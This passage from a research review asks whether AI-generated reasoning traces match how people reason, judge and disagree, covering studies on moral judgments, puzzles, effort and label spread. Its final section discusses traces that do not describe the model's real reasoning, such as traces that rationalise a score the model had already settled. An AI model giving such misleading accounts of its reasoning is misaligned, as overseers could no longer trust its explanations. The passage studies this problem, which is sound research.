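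But the remaining difference is systematic. In one scenario, someone who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth replies, "No because I stole this car." All the people and all the models rejected the excuse, but two of the three people said it was irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model said it was morally wrong. Across duties and excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), while the strongest models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. Inferred traces with this bias would suggest that people were reacting to the theft when most of them were thinking about the toll.

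The last column of the table also shows that the strongest models agreed with each other more than people agreed with each other or with models. A second model's agreement with a trace is therefore poor evidence that either model has found the human reason.

Machidon and colleagues had only five annotators, from a broadly similar cultural background, and ticking a category is a limited form of self-report. Reddit has larger samples of free text, in which people describe a personal conflict and strangers comment on who was in the wrong. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared such comments with models' explanations for 1,618 conflicts. The ten most common values, including autonomy, care and honesty, made up 81.6% of the values in the models' explanations but 35.2% of those in the comments.

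That difference is probably too large to be an artefact, but two features of the study may exaggerate it. Russo and colleagues gave the models rewritten, more abstract versions of the posts to stop them from relying on memorised Reddit threads, so the models had fewer details to respond to. The human comments were also written in public, and people who want to add something new to a long thread may look for an unusual reason, even if a different one first led them to their verdict.

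Law and medicine offer less evidence of this kind. In *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), the co-authors read 300 explanations of why a law did or didn't apply to a case and rated each as unacceptable, acceptable or satisfactory. Such ratings measure whether a reader finds an explanation plausible, not whether a judge reasoned that way. In medicine, Agha, Jalil and colleagues note in *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) that most evaluations score only the final answer. They plan to validate a tool for rating the quality of a model's reasoning, which would not by itself show that doctors think the same way.

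### Whether better prompts or training close the gap

Some of the faults in generated thoughts depend on the prompt. When Kuric and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write the answers of a whole group, they averaged 9 words, compared with 13 for the human participants. When the same model played one participant at a time, its answers averaged 34 words. A different prompt might therefore have reduced the wordiness that Borchers and colleagues observed in GPT-4.1.

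Prompts can also widen the range of reasons a model gives. *LiTEx* (2025) again uses the task of explaining whether a statement follows from a text. It treats each explanation as a point and checks whether the human points fall inside the region spanned by the model's, rather than pairing explanations one by one. The model's explanations covered more of the human range when the prompt listed types of explanation than when it gave only the answer or highlighted words in the text. This test is useful for checking whether a model leaves out reasons that people give. It does not penalise a model for adding reasons that nobody gave, so a model could do well by writing a very varied set.

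Other changes helped less. In Kuric and colleagues' tests, adding details about the participants made no significant difference to the written answers. The clicks chosen by GPT-5.2, a newer model, were no closer to the participants' clicks, and its answers were less varied when it reasoned first. None of the studies in this section tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

Fine-tuning a model on human explanations can bring its average explanation much closer to the human average. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) compares people's explanations of their decisions in several scenarios with a model's. Before fine-tuning, the model's explanations formed a tight cluster far from the human ones. Afterwards, the similarity between the average human explanation and the average generated one was between 0.99 and 1 in every scenario.

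This score again compares averages, so a value that close to 1 doesn't prove that the gap has closed. By the formula above, if any two explanations had a similarity of 0.24, whether people or the model wrote them, the averages would have a similarity of exactly 1. Each generated explanation would then be no more similar to a given person's explanation than a stranger's is. That may be enough to simulate a crowd, but an inferred trace has to represent one person.

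Two projects on simulated students also used fine-tuning, but neither provides the missing evidence about real students' thoughts. Niousha and colleagues report that their simulator scored up to 57.9% on a measure of reasoning alignment. Because they trained it on generated internal dialogue, not recorded thoughts, a high score may show only that it learned to reproduce such dialogue. In *Cognitive Echo*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2025) trained models on records of learners using a tutoring system, then asked the models to think aloud about the experience. They say this reveals what the simulated students "genuinely think", but the real learners may have thought something else as they produced the same records.

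Borchers and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on authentic think-aloud data and checking the results against human protocols. ThoughtTrace is large enough to allow something similar for written thoughts, with some users' notes held out of training for the comparison. A generated thought would need to be closer to the note of the user it imitates than to the notes of other users who sent similar messages.

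## Whether models and people use similar strategies, steps and effort

Two traces can use the same method but share almost no wording. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Kargupta, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the problem is whether dominoes can cover a chessboard that has lost two opposite corners. A person thinking aloud took 166 tokens to answer that they can't, because the missing corners are the same colour and each domino covers one black and one white square. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 7,632 tokens. It wrongly decided that the colours balanced, then ruled out the covering by checking whether each square's row and column numbers add up to an even number, which is the same colouring expressed in numbers.

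Two people can both say "I tried a few combinations until one worked" after very different searches. Researchers therefore compare both the content of reasoning and its form, which includes the steps, their order, how evidence affects decisions, and how much effort each problem takes.

### A puzzle as a search graph

In the Game of 24, players combine four numbers using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24. Wurgaft and colleagues had 640 people think aloud while playing ten rounds each, then turned the transcripts into search graphs. Each node is a set of numbers still available, and each edge is an operation the player considered. A subgoal, such as "I need 6 times 4", is an edge that runs backwards from 24.

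Take the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 10. One player might multiply 2 by 4, add 6 to 10, and then add the results:

{2, 4, 6, 10} → {6, 8, 10} → {8, 16} → {24}

Another might start from the target, decide to look for 6 times 4, and find that 10 − 4 and 6 − 2 provide them. This graph has a backward edge from {24} to {4, 6}, and its forward path is

{2, 4, 6, 10} → {2, 6, 6} → {4, 6} → {24}

Both players succeed, but their graphs share only the first and last nodes. Describing the same steps in different words would not have changed the first player's graph.

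Wurgaft and colleagues had language models write code that builds each graph, and a program checked the arithmetic. To test the models' graphs, two of the researchers made graphs of 50 rounds by hand. The team measured disagreement between two graphs as the number of changes needed to turn one into the other, divided by the sum of the larger node count and the larger edge count. Suppose the first player also muttered "4 times 10 is 40, no", and only one coder recorded it. That coder's graph would have five nodes and four edges, one more of each than the other coder's, so the disagreement would be 2/9, or 0.22.

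All seven language models agreed with the human coders significantly less than the human coders agreed with each other, but for the best models the range of agreement overlapped substantially with the range among humans. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded all 4,947 usable rounds in under two hours for $74, while hand-coding would have taken about 816 hours. Most of the unusable rounds contained no relevant speech, so the results describe people who talk while they think.

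The graphs showed habits that answers alone would not. People set a subgoal in only 9% of rounds. On the 29 problems that required division, they succeeded 20% of the time, and 47% of those who failed never tried dividing. Wurgaft and colleagues also compared people with a program that made random legal moves and tried as many operations as they did. People tended to follow the same short sequences of operations much more than the program did.

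Wurgaft and colleagues studied only people, but the same coding would work on a model's traces. A model that imitated these players well would often fail by overlooking division rather than by making arithmetic errors. But the method needs a task with definite states and moves. Even in this game, a remark like "There has to be some multiplication here" can't be represented in the graph, and story rating has no state comparable to the set of numbers still available.

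### Stages of problem solving

A coarser method, which works for a wider range of problems, labels each sentence by its purpose. In the 1980s, Alan Schoenfeld divided recordings of people solving mathematics problems into episodes such as reading, analysing, planning, exploring, carrying out a plan and verifying. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) applied a version of this scheme to 410,991 sentences that 15 models wrote while solving 100 problems. GPT-5 assigned the labels, and it matched human labels on 86% of a test set of 7,067 sentences.

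The traces of reasoning models followed a regular pattern, with reading, analysis and planning mostly at the start, calculation peaking in the middle, and checking increasing towards the end. One model, Qwen-3-32B, was tested both with and without reasoning. With reasoning, 12% of its tokens went to exploring and 11% to verifying. Without it, the figures were 1% and 3%, and two-thirds of the text was devoted to carrying out a plan.

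Li and colleagues compared models with each other, not with recordings of people. A trace with all of Schoenfeld's stages looks more like a person at work than a bare calculation does, but stages as broad as reading, planning and checking would also fit many textbook solutions, which leave out most of the thinking behind them. To show that models resemble people, researchers would need to label people's protocols on the same problems and compare the proportions and order of the stages.

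### Twenty-eight elements of reasoning

Kargupta and colleagues made a comparison of this kind with a more detailed scheme. They drew 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science and sorted them into four groups:

- four general qualities, such as logical coherence
- five forms of self-management, such as setting goals and judging one's own knowledge
- seven ways of organising information, such as by cause or by sequence
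- twelve operations, such as checking a step, generalising from a case, or forward chaining, which means reasoning from known facts towards a goal

GPT-4.1 marked where each element appeared in a trace and scored it 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for present.

The first version of the study analysed more than 170,000 model traces but only 54 human ones, from 18 people who thought aloud while solving a small subset of the same problems. Human annotators coded 30 traces for the direct comparison. Abstraction was strongly present in 54% of human traces and 36% of model traces, and self-awareness in 49% of human traces and 19% of model traces. Kargupta and colleagues concluded that people use nested structures and monitor themselves, while models rely on "shallow forward chaining".

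A later version has a much larger human sample. Kargupta and colleagues recruited 240 people through Prolific and wrote 30 problems that needed no expertise: ten mathematical story problems, ten that asked for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten open-ended cases. Each person thought aloud while solving about six randomly chosen problems. After exclusions, 1,346 traces from 236 people remained. For comparison, 15 models each solved all 30 problems.

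The model traces were longer, with a median of 475 words against 326 for the human traces. Longer traces can contain more elements, so the researchers adjusted each score for the logarithm of the trace's length. The table gives the adjusted averages for five elements.

| Element | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Forward chaining | 1.11 | 1.69 |
| Dividing a problem and combining the parts | 0.86 | 1.52 |
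| Abstraction | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Checking steps | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Backtracking | 0.22 | 0.30 |

Abstraction is now more common in the models than in people, the opposite of the first result. The larger sample could explain the change, but the problems, models and coding method also changed. The earlier claim that people reason more abstractly than models no longer has much support.

Most elements scored higher in models, but people may have used some of them without saying so. Think-aloud speech is incomplete, while a model's written reasoning usually spells out its steps. The two exceptions, self-awareness and awareness of one's situation, are more informative because people scored higher on them despite saying less overall.

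In one problem, a friend takes a day or two to answer texts, and the solver must work out what is wrong and what to do. A participant and the model Olmo-3-7B both diagnosed a mismatch in communication styles. The participant reasoned from their own feelings, saying that timely texting mattered to them, while the model discussed "the situation the user described", much as the trace for the genie story began with what "the user" wanted. Nobody told the models in this study to imitate a particular person, but the prompts Zhang and colleagues used to infer raters' reasons didn't either, so inferred traces could easily show the same detachment.

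People and models also responded differently when a problem had no fixed procedure. On the open-ended cases, people mentioned their goals and the limits of their knowledge slightly more often than on the story problems and checked their reasoning about as much, whereas models did all three less often. Kargupta and colleagues suggest that models learned to check themselves through training on problems with verifiable answers. If so, traces for matters of taste, such as an engagement score, may express less doubt than people felt when making the same judgments.

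People's correct traces scored 77% higher for logical coherence than their incorrect ones, but the gap in model traces was less than a quarter as large. Because a model's reasoning can stay coherent when it is wrong, a trace that a model infers for a pupil's mistake may look more coherent than the pupil's thinking was, even if it names the right misconception.

The evidence that people and models reason similarly is strongest for successful traces. The elements that best predicted a correct answer were largely the same for both, and the typical sequences in their successful traces shared five of seven elements. Kargupta and colleagues point out that these elements may reflect what the problems require of any solver. If so, the overlap is weak evidence that people and models think alike, because there may be few other ways to reach the right answer.

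### One model of choice, fitted to people and machines

All the methods so far depend on what people say and models write. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) instead infers strategies from choices in a simple game. The player has four buttons, and each press shows red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player makes between 2 and 15 presses, with some buttons temporarily unavailable, and then names the biased button. Forty-six people played 100 games each, and language models played a text version.

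At the start, each button has a 25% chance of being the biased one. If the player presses A and sees red, the probability that A is biased rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.5), or 37.5%. If the player sees green, it falls to 6.25%. The best strategy is always to press the available button most likely to be biased, and to name the most likely button at the end. It succeeds in 67.8% of games. People succeeded in about 61%, roughly the same as the best models.

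The game separates gathering evidence from interpreting it. Suppose a player is right in 58% of games but could have been right in 64% by drawing the best conclusion from the same button presses. Poor interpretation accounts for those 6 percentage points. Choosing the best buttons as well would have raised accuracy to 67.8%, so poor choice of buttons accounts for the other 3.8 points.

Eight models played with both low and high reasoning settings. Extended reasoning reduced their losses from interpretation by an average of 10.9 points, but their losses from choosing buttons by only 3.0. With extended reasoning, several models interpreted evidence at least as well as people, but every model was worse than people at choosing buttons, nearly always significantly. A shortage of reasoning doesn't explain this well, because the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b wrote about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens when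 choosing buttons and 2,000 to 5,000 for the final answer, yet its button choices benefited less.

Guiomar and colleagues then fitted one mathematical model of choice to people and machines, with parameters for four tendencies:

- **Memory** determines how the player weights old and new evidence. With a positive value β, evidence from n rounds ago has the weight e^(−βn), so at β = 0.5 a result from three rounds ago counts for only 22% of a new one. A negative value makes the earliest evidence count most, and zero gives all evidence equal weight.
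- **Strategy** covers how quickly the player moves from exploring to following the evidence, and how firmly the final answer follows the player's belief. A player who is 60% sure of A, and otherwise undecided, would name A 60% of the time at a firmness of 1 and about 87% at a firmness of 2.
- **Choice bias** is a preference for certain buttons, or for repeating a choice, regardless of the evidence.
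- **Occlusion awareness** is how well the player takes account of unavailable buttons.

According to these fits, extended reasoning made models more like people in how they accumulated evidence and turned beliefs into a final answer. It narrowed the difference in how they chose buttons but did not eliminate it.

Part of this convergence may have little to do with human thinking. People came within seven points of the best possible success rate, so almost any improvement in a poor player would also make it more like a person. The fitted parameters are a stricter test because they describe how a player departs from the best strategy. Two players can lose equally often, one through forgetfulness and the other through stubbornness. But a different model of decision-making might fit the same choices equally well.

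If the pattern extends beyond this game, inferred traces may explain how a person reached a conclusion from given facts better than they explain which facts the person looked for. For example, a trace might explain reasonably well why a product's ratings and price attracted a shopper, but less reliably why the shopper opened that product's page first.

### Trace length and thinking time

The simplest comparison is between a trace's length in tokens and the time people take on the same problem. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), by de Varda and colleagues, found that models tended to write longer traces for problems, and types of task, that took people longer. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports correlations of 0.34 to 0.89 across seven tasks, including arithmetic, logic and intuitive reasoning. Trace length therefore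 accounted for about 12% to 79% of the variation in people's average times.

Longer problems take people longer to read and may also lead models to write more, so some of this agreement could come from problem length. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) examines this for problems that require choosing the best explanation. Problem length alone correlated at 0.669 with people's response times. After the researchers controlled for problem length, the length of traces from OpenAI's larger open-weight model was still clearly related to people's response times.

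The agreement also holds across settings of reasoning effort. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, ran two models at three settings on six tasks, and the match with human times was nearly identical at each setting. In arithmetic, the models' traces also tracked small differences in difficulty that depended on how a problem was presented. Hu and Wang conclude that models acquire the match in training.

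This is good evidence that many of the same problems are hard for models and people, but it is little evidence that they take similar steps. In the Game of 24, a program that made random moves would usually take longer on puzzles with few solutions, and people probably would too. The order of difficulty could be the same for both even if they searched in completely different ways.

### Who keeps going, and who gives up

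Average times also don't show what happens within a single problem. Han-yu Wang (2026) reanalysed de Varda and colleagues' data in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem. The main test used visual puzzles in which people work out a rule from example grids and apply it to a new grid. Model traces were again longer on puzzles that took people more time, but the correlations were weak, between 0.16 and 0.30.

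On the same puzzle, people who succeeded spent about 27% longer than people who failed, while models that failed wrote longer traces than models that succeeded. Some failed human attempts were brief, with a median of 16 edits to the grid in the fastest quarter compared with 79 in the slowest. Failed model traces also contained more hesitant words, such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful traces of the same length.

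The evidence from other tasks is less consistent. The same pattern appeared in intuitive reasoning problems, although the difference between people's successful and failed attempts was not statistically significant on its own. On a test of relational reasoning, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed the two groups separately. A joint analysis found a difference between the groups, but each model had made only five to eight errors. Each model also attempted each problem only once, so we cannot compare a model's successful and failed attempts at the same problem.

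The length of an inferred trace is a poor guide to how hard the person worked. A long, hesitant trace that ends in a pupil's wrong answer suggests that the pupil struggled to the end, but the pupil may have given up after a few seconds.

### Making the same mistakes

Shared mistakes are better evidence of similar strategies than shared difficulty is, because there are usually many ways to be wrong. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday problems. In one, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. Both people and models often got this wrong, though they did well when the soup was on the stove. A second group of people tended to repeat their errors when they saw a problem again, and some justified them, so inattention was not the main cause.

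The model that best matched people was Google's gemma-4-12b, whose accuracy across problem types had a correlation of 0.89 with theirs. Studdiford and Lupyan altered activity inside the models and found that the similarity to people depended mainly on neurons that responded to a problem's specific content rather than its abstract structure. They argue that people and models both rely heavily on matching familiar patterns. The intervention supports this directly for the models, but the evidence for people is still their pattern of errors, which other processes could also produce.

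More accurate models were less like people in this respect. DeepSeek-R1 answered 90% of the problems correctly, compared with 71% for people, and matched people's responses less closely. Its traces still gave detailed predictions of how accurate people would be. A trace can therefore reflect how hard a problem is for people without containing the mistake they make on it. For example, a stronger model might write at length about the soup and eventually take into account that it is on the table, a detail the person who answered "warmer" missed.

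## Whether generated reasoning reproduces human disagreement

If some people think the soup on the table gets warmer and others think it gets colder, a model that stands in for people in general should give both answers, in about the right proportions and for the reasons people have. Models usually reproduce the most common answer better than the spread of answers. They come closer to the spread when researchers tell them how a few people answered, but even when the spread matches, the model's reasons may differ from people's.

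### The spread of answers

A label distribution is the share of people who give each answer to an item. Suppose ten people rate how engaging a story is, and two models each write ten traces for it:

| Score | People | Model A's traces | Model B's traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both models most often give a 2, so they do equally well on a test that checks only the majority label. Only Model B matches the spread. One measure of the gap between two distributions p and q is the total variation distance:

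½ × (the sum of |p(y) − q(y)| over all answers y)

For Model A this is ½ × (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.4, which means four of its ten traces would need a different score to match the people. For Model B it is 0. Researchers with only a pooled score, as with the genie story, couldn't tell the two models apart.

### Swapping human explanations for generated ones

*A Rose by Any Other Name* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that generated reasoning can replace human reasoning here. It uses Hong and colleagues' task of labelling a statement true, false or impossible to judge from a text. For each of 341 items, 100 crowd workers had chosen a label, and four experts had each chosen a label and explained it. The study aimed to predict how the crowd workers had divided from the experts' labels and explanations.

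The method came from an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Seeing the Big through the Small* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024). They turned each item into a multiple-choice question and recorded the model's scores for A, B and C as the first token of its answer. They converted these scores into shares, such as 60%, 30% and 10%, and compared them with the workers' shares, treating the model's uncertainty as a prediction of how much the workers would disagree.

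In the later study, Chen and colleagues replaced the experts' explanations with generated ones. They had a model generate as many explanations as it could for each label and kept the longest ones. The prompt included one explanation for each expert's choice, so if three experts had chosen "true" and one "false", it had three explanations for "true" and one for "false". In another condition, they ignored the experts' choices and included one explanation per label. The table gives the average total variation distance from the workers' labels, so lower is better.

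| Added to the prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.289 | 0.284 |
| Experts' labels and explanations | 0.223 | 0.269 |
| Experts' labels, generated explanations | 0.226 | 0.266 |
| One generated explanation per label | 0.275 | 0.310 |

With the experts' labels, generated explanations worked as well as human ones. Without those labels, GPT-4o kept only about a fifth of the improvement, and Llama 3 did worse than with no explanations. Providing one explanation per label may have suggested that people were evenly split, which would be wrong for most items. On a separate measure of whether items that divide people in similar ways also get similar predictions, GPT-4o kept about three-quarters of the improvement without human labels.

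The main comparison did not test the experts' labels alone, so it is hard to say how much the explanations added. In *Seeing the Big through the Small*, the experts' explanations without their labels reduced Llama 3's distance only from 0.284 to 0.281, while adding the labels reduced it to 0.266. Another model, Mixtral, gained more from the explanations alone. The content of the explanations matters to some extent, because Llama 3's predictions became clearly worse when Chen and colleagues replaced them with explanations from a different item that supported the same label.

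They also had one person judge 1,581 of the generated explanations. The explanations this person rejected as unfaithful to the text or unhelpful worked at least as well in the prompt as the accepted ones. The differences were tiny, but they are a reason not to treat success on this test as a sign that the explanations are good, let alone that they match what the workers thought.

The models dated from 2024 and did not reason at length before answering. Each explanation was also a rationalisation, because the model was given the label before it wrote the explanation.

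### Models trained to find the right answer

Reasoning models generate a reasoning trace about an item before they answer, so their predictions might reflect more of the ways people could see it. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on hate speech, emotions in online posts, and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. It compared reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series with ordinary chat models, which were run both with and without an instruction to reason step by step. Each of these three conditions was tested with five model sizes, two ways of expressing a prediction, and prompts with or without examples, for a total of 60 setups.

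The hardest test used items on which between a third and half of the annotators disagreed with the majority. Each model estimated the share of annotators who applied a label, such as "hate speech". The reasoning models beat the ordinary ones in only 18% of comparisons, while step-by-step prompting improved the ordinary models in 70%. The table shows the average error in the estimated share for prompts without examples.

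| Dataset | Ordinary model, no reasoning | Ordinary model, step by step | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 |
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 |

The reasoning models' averages are not as bad as the 18% suggests. The models did worse than step-by-step prompting on all five datasets, but on four they did better than ordinary models that didn't reason. On randomly chosen items, where people agreed more often, the reasoning models' estimates were more accurate than the ordinary models' in 62% of comparisons. But none of the averages in the table is good. The true share on the divisive items was always between a third and two-thirds, so answering "half" every time would never have been wrong by more than 0.167.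 The models had no information showing that the researchers had picked divisive items, but recognising disagreement matters most on such items.

Ni and colleagues suggest that the cause is training with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer against a single correct one. They read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart made different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model's output focused on the annotation guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary model's output discussed how people from different backgrounds might react. Lengthening the reasoning models' output rarely helped.

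This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards. DeepSeek applied them directly only to the largest of its models in the test, and trained the smaller ones to imitate that model's output.

How a model expressed its prediction also made a large difference. In 98% of comparisons on the divisive items, asking for the share directly gave a closer estimate than sampling ten answers and counting them. The sampling prompt asked for the most likely human label, which would have pushed the answers towards the majority. But a set of inferred traces is also a sample of this kind, because each trace ends in one answer. A model could therefore correctly estimate that 40% of people would object to a post, yet write very few traces that end in an objection.

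### How rewards narrow the range of reasoning

The effect of reward training on variety can be measured more directly in a number puzzle, because a program can list every valid solution. In Countdown, as in the Game of 24, the player combines a few numbers to reach a target. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, trained a small model on the puzzle with rewards for correct answers and sampled 320 attempts at each test problem. Between an early and a late stage of training, the chance that a single attempt succeeded rose from 5% to 29%, but the share of all valid solutions found across the 320 attempts fell from 34% to 11%.

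Most of the loss happened at the first step. When the researchers supplied only the opening of a neglected solution, such as "4 ×", the trained model completed a solution of that kind 21% of the time, compared with 2% when it generated its own opening. It could still carry out these solutions but now rarely started them. Rewards strengthen openings that the model already uses often and successfully, so it uses the others less and less.

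Something similar could happen when a model generates reasons for a rating. If it begins almost every trace about a weak story by calling the story incoherent, it may rarely write that the subject was dull, even though it could argue that well if given the first sentence. This is an extrapolation, because there is no list of valid reasons for a story's rating to check the traces against.

The narrowing can be reduced. Zhou and Li found that a model trained on worked examples kept more than twice as much variety, and they recovered some of the lost solutions by blending the model from late in training with an earlier version. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) reports that training on varied correct solutions from the original model also reduces the loss of variety.

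### Thirty people and thirty runs

More recent reasoning models also vary too little. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate from 0 to 100 how likely one event was to follow from another, such as worse traffic after an accident on the highway. Between 25 and 30 people rated each of 210 pairs, and eight reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated each pair 30 times. The models' ratings almost never varied as much as people's, and Gemini 3's varied less on every pair. Models came closest to people on events that nearly everyone considered very likely or very unlikely. When a new group of people rated 30 of the pairs, their ratings had about the same spread as the first group's.

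Running one model thirty times is more like asking one person thirty times than asking thirty people, so the runs would naturally disagree somewhat less than people do. But researchers who infer reasoning traces by rejection sampling also rely on repeated runs of one model to produce different interpretations of an item.

Describing a different person in each prompt does not reliably solve the problem. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models the demographic profiles of respondents to an unpublished 2010 survey about buying instant noodles in Korea. Several models predicted the choice of brand well, but they did worse on the number of packs bought. Even the best model's distribution was more than twice as far from the human one as a baseline that predicted the same overall human distribution for every promotion. Asking for reasoning before the answer made the match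 worse, perhaps because a model that has written one reason for buying two packs is less likely to buy five. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) similarly found that reasoning did not consistently help models match the answers of different groups in opinion surveys.

### Reasons for the answers a trace rejects

A trace that ends in one answer may still contain reasons for other answers. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Threading the Needle*, give the example of Ash, who fails a test and then passes on a second attempt. Asked how Ash will feel, DeepSeek-R1 chose "accomplished", but its trace also included the idea that passing could take away Ash's anxiety, which is a reason to choose "relieved".

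Chen and colleagues object to the approach in *A Rose by Any Other Name* because a model that has to explain a given label never compares the options and may invent reasons for an implausible label. They instead extracted statements for and against each option from traces that a model had written before answering. A smaller model then used these statements to rank the options. The table shows the agreement between its ranking and people's, measured by Kendall's tau.

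| Statements given to the second model | Inference from a text | Social situations | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.497 | 0.545 | 0.540 |
| Supporting statements from DeepSeek-R1's traces | 0.605 | 0.650 | 0.611 |
| Human explanations | 0.741 | 0.405 | 0.451 |

Statements in favour of an option predicted people's preferences better than statements against it. In most settings, supporting statements alone predicted them better than both kinds together. Chen and colleagues noticed that the opposing statements in the traces were often vague, while the supporting ones were clear. They add that the second model may simply respond more strongly to clear support.

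The human explanations did much better than the traces on the inference task, where experts had written several clear explanations per item. Unlike the traces, those explanations also revealed which labels the experts had chosen. On the other two tasks, the human comments were sparse and often vague, so their low scores do not show that generated reasons are closer to people's thinking than people's own reasons are.

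The results suggest that one trace can cover several of the answers people give. Researchers who use only its conclusion discard that information. But they can't tell from the trace how many people would find each reason persuasive, or whether those who chose "relieved" were thinking about Ash's anxiety.

### What determines a model's spread

Generated explanations helped models predict human disagreement in one study, but reasoning models did badly at it in another. An experiment in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) helps explain these seemingly conflicting findings. Seven reasoning models answered inference questions after being given their own traces or those of the other models. A trace usually brought a model's label distribution closer to people's, whichever model had written it.

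On one set of items, the source of the reasoning trace accounted for more than 99% of the variation in how often the models' top answer was correct, but only 9% of the variation in how far their answer distributions were from people's. The model reading the trace accounted for 83% of the variation in that distance. The trace therefore determined the model's top answer, but how the model divided the remaining probability depended mostly on the model itself. A spread of answers that resembles people's is weak evidence about the reasons in the trace, because most of the spread doesn't come from them.

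The studies also make different comparisons. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* compares a reasoning model before and after it reasons, while Ni and colleagues compare a reasoning model with a different model. A reasoning model can improve by reasoning and still do worse than an ordinary model that reasons step by step.

The models in *A Rose by Any Other Name* had a further advantage, because their best results came from prompts that showed how four experts had labelled the same item, which already revealed some of the disagreement. The models that Ni and colleagues tested had no human labels for the item and had to predict disagreement from the text alone. That disagreement may also have been harder to predict, since whether a post counts as hate speech probably depends more on the reader than whether one sentence follows from another does.

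A model can do well on one measure of spread and badly on another, because its preference among A, B and C, its stated estimate of the share of people who choose an answer, and its answers over thirty runs are different quantities. *Seeing the Big through the Small* adds that two sets of predictions can be about equally far from people's labels on average but have very different shapes.

### The same spread for different reasons

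Even a perfect match on all these measures would not show that the model's reasons match people's. In the invented example, Model B gave six 2s, three 3s and one 4, as the people did. Suppose four of the six people who gave a 2 were bored by the subject and two were confused by the plot, while all six of Model B's traces for a 2 cite the plot. The total variation distance is still 0, but at least four of those six traces give the wrong reason.

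People can also change their reasons while keeping the same label. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, had the same five annotators judge each statement twice, first against a sentence and later against the photograph that the sentence described. The researchers compared the explanations for 170 statements on which the pattern of disagreement had changed. Annotators kept both their label and their reason in 234 cases, and kept their label but gave a different reason in 157. Some change was to be expected because the photograph contained new evidence, but comparing the labels alone would have missed it.

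Annotators can also give the same reason for different labels. Hong and colleagues describe two annotators who both pointed out that the text didn't mention something. One concluded that the statement was impossible to judge, and the other that it was false. A model that reproduced their disagreement by giving each a different kind of reason would match the labels but misrepresent both annotators' reasoning.

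A stricter test would compare both labels and reasons for each person. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, came close to this by training models on hundreds of labels and explanations from each of four annotators. The annotators had recognisable habits, though these included sentence length and phrasing as well as the kinds of reason they gave. A program could identify the writer 96% of the time from 50 explanations by the same annotator, but only 57% of the time from a single explanation.

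The trained models reproduced these habits well over many items. On single items from the inference task, however, a judge model given a generated answer and the four annotators' real ones matched it to the intended person at most 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On the task of rating how closely two sentences matched in meaning, the figure was up to 56%. With enough examples from one person, a model can learn how that person tends to explain their choices, but an inferred trace has to give the reason for one particular choice.

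## Whether a trace describes the model's own reasoning

Researchers have also tested whether a trace describes how the model that wrote it reached its answer, and they have found many cases where it does not. How much this matters for an inferred trace depends on what someone claims about it.

### When the model's own reasoning matters

A researcher might treat the genie trace only as a hypothesis that the worker gave the story a 2 because the scenes change too abruptly. That hypothesis could be true however the model came to write it. To test it, the researcher needs evidence about the worker, such as the worker's other ratings, because studying the model's computation would neither support nor refute it.

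Suppose the researcher offers the trace as evidence that the model judges stories as the worker does. The trace can support that claim only if it describes how the model judged. Suppose the model's traces give incoherence as a reason for low scores, as the worker would, but the model actually gives higher scores to longer stories. The model would then score a long, confusing story high and the worker would score it low, even though the traces had always given the worker's reasons.

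Rejection sampling falls between these two cases. The prompt hides the human score, but the model's own score might already be determined once it has processed the story, and the reasoning then written to fit that score. The kept traces would then rationalise the model's score, which matches the human one. They could still be useful hypotheses, but the method would lose its main advantage over explanations written with the human score in view.

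### Hints that the trace leaves out

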